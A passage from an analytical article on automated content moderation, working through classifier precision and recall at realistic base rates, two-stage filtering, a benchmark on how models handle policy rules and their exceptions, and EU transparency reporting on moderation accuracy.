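| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.38% | 3.48% | 164 | 836 | about 34,800 | 0.47% |
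| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.08% | 32.75% | 941 | 59 | about 327,200 | 0.29% |
| MiShield | 91.99% | 9.76% | 920 | 80 | about 97,500 | 0.93% |

On the benchmark, the same three systems had a precision of 82%, 85% and 90%, because half of its sets were harmful. In the million posts, even MiShield raises 106 false alarms for every harmful post it catches.

Claude's 32.75% error rate counts every harmless set that it didn't pass. Its benchmark precision implies that it labelled 47 of the 287 harmless sets unsafe and apparently gave no valid label for another 47. If the platform passed posts without a valid label, Claude would flag about 163,600 harmless posts, with a precision of 0.57%. If it held those posts for a further check, the 32.75% rate would apply.

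For half of MiShield's flags to be correct at the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The benchmark is too small to measure a rate that low. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the benchmark's 287 harmless sets. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.09%, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 3,300 harmless posts.

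The assumed rate of one harmful post in a thousand may be too high. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of all violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and harm that exists only in combination is presumably rarer. If 100 posts in a million were harmful instead of 1,000, MiShield's precision would fall to about 0.09%.

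### Why real traffic could give different rates

The false-positive rates in the table probably overstate the problem for ordinary posts. Many of the benchmark's harmless sets resemble harmful ones, while most real posts show birthdays, meals and pets.

Suppose 2% of a platform's harmless posts look as suspicious as the benchmark's, and MiShield flags 9.76% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. With these invented shares, false alarms would fall from 97,500 to about 2,900 and precision would rise to 24%.

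Recall on real posts could also be lower than 92%, because real risks include new patterns and culturally specific symbols, as *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* acknowledges.

A platform can easily estimate the false-positive rate by running the classifier on a random sample of its own posts. If only one post in a thousand is harmful, the share of posts flagged exceeds the false-positive rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so no one has to label the sample. Measuring recall takes much more work, because a random sample would need about 100,000 posts to include 100 harmful ones, and someone would have to review the sample to find them.

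### A cheap filter followed by a stronger check

Few platforms could remove everything that such a classifier flags. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. At the benchmark's rates, a platform that automatically removed everything MiShield flagged would wrongly remove almost 10% of content.

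The usual remedy is to moderate in two stages. A fast filter checks every post, and a stronger model or a person examines only the posts it flags. This can save a lot of computing time. In the violent-video study by Mokhtari and colleagues, one audio-visual model needed 6.2 seconds of GPU time per clip, so checking a million such clips would take about 1,700 GPU-hours. A filter with the OpenAI service's rates would flag about 34,900 of them, and checking only those with the audio-visual model would take about 60 GPU-hours.

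The flaw is that the stronger check never sees what the filter lets through. The recall of the whole system is

R = R₁ × R₂,

where R₁ is the filter's recall and R₂ is the share of the harmful posts flagged by the filter that the stronger check also catches. Since R₂ can't exceed 1, the system can never catch more than the filter does. With OpenAI's service as the filter, even a perfect reviewer would catch only 164 of the 1,000 harmful posts.

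If MiShield did the second check and its benchmark rates still applied, the two checks together would catch 151 harmful posts and flag about 3,400 harmless ones. Precision would rise from 0.47% to 4.3%, and a team that looked only at precision would consider this a success. The actual number of false alarms would probably be higher, because different models are likely to flag the same harmless posts.

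Using MiShield as the filter would raise the limit to 920, but people or a stronger model would then have to review about 98,400 posts. At 30 seconds each, that would take 820 hours.

A filter can work for relational harm without binding anything, as long as it errs on the side of flagging. A rule that flags every picture containing a child and wine would send both dinner pictures to the stronger check, which could determine who is drinking. The number of unnecessary checks depends on how many harmless pictures have the same contents. A filter that passes both dinner pictures is much worse, because no later stage can correct the mistake.

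A platform can look for such misses by sending a random sample of passed posts to the stronger check. With OpenAI's service as the filter, 10,000 passed posts would include about nine harmful ones, enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure it precisely. User reports can also reveal misses, but only those that users notice and report.

The stronger check is often automated. According to Shopifreaks (2026), a trade newsletter, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. Meta plans to rely more on language models over the next few years and to focus human reviewers on the most sensitive and difficult cases. If the filter and the model that checks its flags both mistake victims for aggressors, the second model won't prevent those errors.

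### When the final model reads a description

In some systems, perception models instead describe a video, and a language model decides from their descriptions. The language model has no access to anything the descriptions leave out, much as the stronger check never receives a post that the filter passes.

Mokhtari and colleagues compared several designs of this kind on the XD-Violence clips. They collected video descriptions and detected objects, sounds and speech, then passed the same observations to one reasoning model in three ways. They also tested a single model that received the clip itself.

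| How the evidence reached the final model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Picture and sound, directly | 0.968 |
| All observations as one text, in order of time | 0.967 |
| A graph of linked observations, which the model searched with tools | 0.935 |
| Reports from separate video, sound and speech agents | 0.930 |

The plain text did as well as the single model, while the more elaborate designs did worse. The researchers examined 40 clips that the graph version got wrong and the plain text got right. In ten, the model stopped searching before it reached the incident. In nine, it read the decisive evidence and still answered that the clip needed no attention. In another eight, false object detections misled it.

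The original prompt instructed the describing model to mention weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries only if they were visible, but the model ended 91% of its descriptions with a denial such as "No weapons, fire, vehicles or injuries are visible", sometimes just after describing a gun. With a neutral prompt, 6% of the descriptions contained a negation.

The denials also created 11,188 apparent contradictions between the descriptions and other observations, such as a detected gunshot. The new prompt reduced these to 16. The F1 scores all come from the corrected version, so they don't show how much the fault would have reduced accuracy. But a moderation team that stored only the descriptions could easily have mistaken denials caused by the prompt for evidence that a clip was harmless.

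Descriptions let a reviewer check what a decision was based on. When Mokhtari and colleagues hid the observations that the plain-text version had cited, 49% of its decisions changed, compared with 0.6% when they hid the same number of other observations. But the pipeline used about three times as much GPU time as the single model. Each description also had at most 40 words for four seconds of video, which leaves little room to say who did what in a crowded fight.

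The high F1 scores also depend on how common violence was in the test. The single model's estimated 16 misses and 16 false alarms correspond to a recall of about 97% and a false-positive rate of about 5.3%. At those rates, if 2,000 of a million clips were violent, the model would catch about 1,940 of them and wrongly flag about 53,000 normal clips. Precision would be 3.5%, and F1 would fall to about 0.07. A stricter threshold would probably prevent many of the false alarms, since the model ranked violent clips above normal ones almost perfectly. However, the test's 300 normal clips are too few to estimate how many.

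### Relations between the rules

A model can work out who is drinking the wine and still give the wrong verdict, because rules have exceptions. A platform might prohibit pictures of children drinking alcohol but allow one in a public-health campaign. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can handle relations between rules and their exceptions, which are in the policy rather than the picture.

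They took public rules from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury. They broke these into 93 small rules about what the content shows, the setting in which people see it, or its purpose. They then labelled 92 relations between the rules:

- In 31 cases, one rule overrides another, as when a platform allows prohibited violence in a post that condemns it.
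- In 24, one rule changes how strictly another applies, for example by allowing content behind a warning screen.
- In 13, one rule applies only if another condition holds, such as a ban on violent images that someone shares to celebrate the violence.
- In 24, the rules apply independently.

The benchmark has 2,166 image-text cases. Models had to identify which rules applied, name the relations between rules, and decide whether a case contained enough information for a verdict. For the 1,248 cases without enough information, the models then received an audience and a purpose, such as children and education, and had to say whether the post complied. Lu and colleagues tested ten models, five of which appear below. The first four columns give macro-F1, and the last gives the share of cases in which a model got the outcome right for every context supplied.

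| Model | Rules that apply | Relations between rules | Enough information | Outcome in context | Every context right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4% |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8% |
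| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2% |

LlavaGuard's 4.7 on the relation task is weak evidence about how it would moderate a post, although Lu and colleagues regard the relations between rules as the main bottleneck. The task gave models only the policy text and asked them to use four technical labels. A model could apply an exception correctly without labelling it an override, and LlavaGuard's training did not include such labels.

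The last column is closer to what a platform needs. The best model got every context right in only 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for the experts. A model may correctly allow a medical photograph for adults but give the wrong answer when the audience or purpose changes.

The researchers spelled out the policy's rules and their relations, but this didn't solve the problem. Scores for judging whether there was enough information changed by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

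They also suggest that frontier models force a verdict when context is missing, but the evidence for this is mixed. When the text, the image and the two together were all insufficient, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4%. When all three were sufficient, their scores were not much higher, at 16.2% and 8.2%. A case apparently counts as correct only if all three answers are right, so guessing would score 12.5%. InternVL3.5-8B scored 55.3% and 1.7% on the same two groups, which suggests that it called most cases undecidable.

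Some of the labels may also favour the tested models. GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model each labelled every case twice, and experts reviewed every case where the four answers differed. The experts checked only a random 300 of the cases where all four agreed.

A model that recognises when a post is missing context could send it to someone who can look at the account or the rest of the thread. The benchmark can't show how often a platform would need this, because the researchers deliberately included many incomplete cases.

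### Who bears the errors

A person who posts a video of being attacked could lose the video, or even their account, if the classifier mistakes them for the aggressor. In Baker and colleagues' tests, the models mistook 37% of victims for aggressors. The same error could protect an attacker if a platform acted only against the person it identified as the aggressor.

Journalists and teachers are more exposed to errors about a post's purpose. LlavaGuard's F1 was 83.7 for rules about what a post shows, but only 35.9 for rules about why someone posted it. Such a model might recognise the injury in a news photograph but miss that the photograph is news. It could also accept a false educational purpose. F1 doesn't show which mistake is more common. Models that reject a whole post because one part is alarming would add to the wrongful removals.

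When a platform leaves a harmful post up, the harm falls on viewers and on the people in the picture, such as the child drinking wine. The people pictured may not know the post exists. A person whose post is removed has a better chance of finding out, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give reasons for restricting content.

Appeals are better evidence of wrongful removals than of missed harm. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions about users' content or accounts in two years. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. People are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong, so 52% is not the error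 rate of moderation as a whole.

Users can also challenge a decision to leave content up, but only if they notice the content. The disputes that Appeals Centre Europe accepts include those over potentially violating content that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

In the million-post calculation, automatically removing everything MiShield flags would take down about 106 harmless posts for each harmful one. That would be better than removing nothing only if leaving up one harmful post did at least as much damage as 106 wrongful removals. A platform might accept that ratio for child abuse but would be unlikely to accept it for a picture of underage drinking.

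### What platforms have to report in the EU

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* sets out how. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", with separate rows for each moderation system, such as a classifier. They may also report images, video, audio and text separately. The largest platforms must break the figures down by official EU language.

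Recall is an odd metric to request for removed content, because it depends on the harmful posts the system left up. A platform must describe its method, but the template doesn't specify how to find those posts or how many to check.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. They studied eight large platforms and found very different figures:

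| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is a poor measure of moderation when harm is rare, because a system can miss much of the harm and still classify almost all content correctly. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100%, but its recall is 52%. YouTube's recall of 0.15% may reflect an unusual way of calculating it, since otherwise its automated systems missed nearly all violations in user content.

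High precision can also give a false sense of security. Social Media Today quotes TikTok's statement that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct, but a system could achieve that rate by removing only obvious violations.

Even accurate totals would not reveal a weakness on relational harm. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 violating posts involve relational harm, and that a platform catches 95% of the others. Its overall recall would be 94.05% if it missed every relational case and 95.05% if it caught them all. A separate row for a classifier that covers minors and alcohol would help a little, but it would still combine pictures where the classification depends on who is drinking with pictures where it doesn't.

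The language breakdown wouldn't help either, because the regulation leaves out violations that appear only in images. Trujillo and colleagues also found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave these figures by country instead of language, and that Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

The European Commission also requires a measure of how much users see illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of views. This measure could capture harm that the classifiers missed, but only if the people or models labelling the sample recognise it. Meta attributed an increase in the prevalence of some violations in 2025 largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affect how its samples are labelled. If the labellers overlook who is holding the glass, the measure will miss the same harm as the classifier.

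Researchers can't fill the gap from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. It describes each action but contains neither the post nor a way to find it, so no one can check whether a removal depended on a relation. Its totals also don't always match the platforms' reports. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database.

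A regulator that wanted to know about relational harm would have to request a separate test with relation-swapped pairs. The current template has a field for contextual information, so a platform could publish its recall and false-positive rate on such pairs without waiting for the rules to change.
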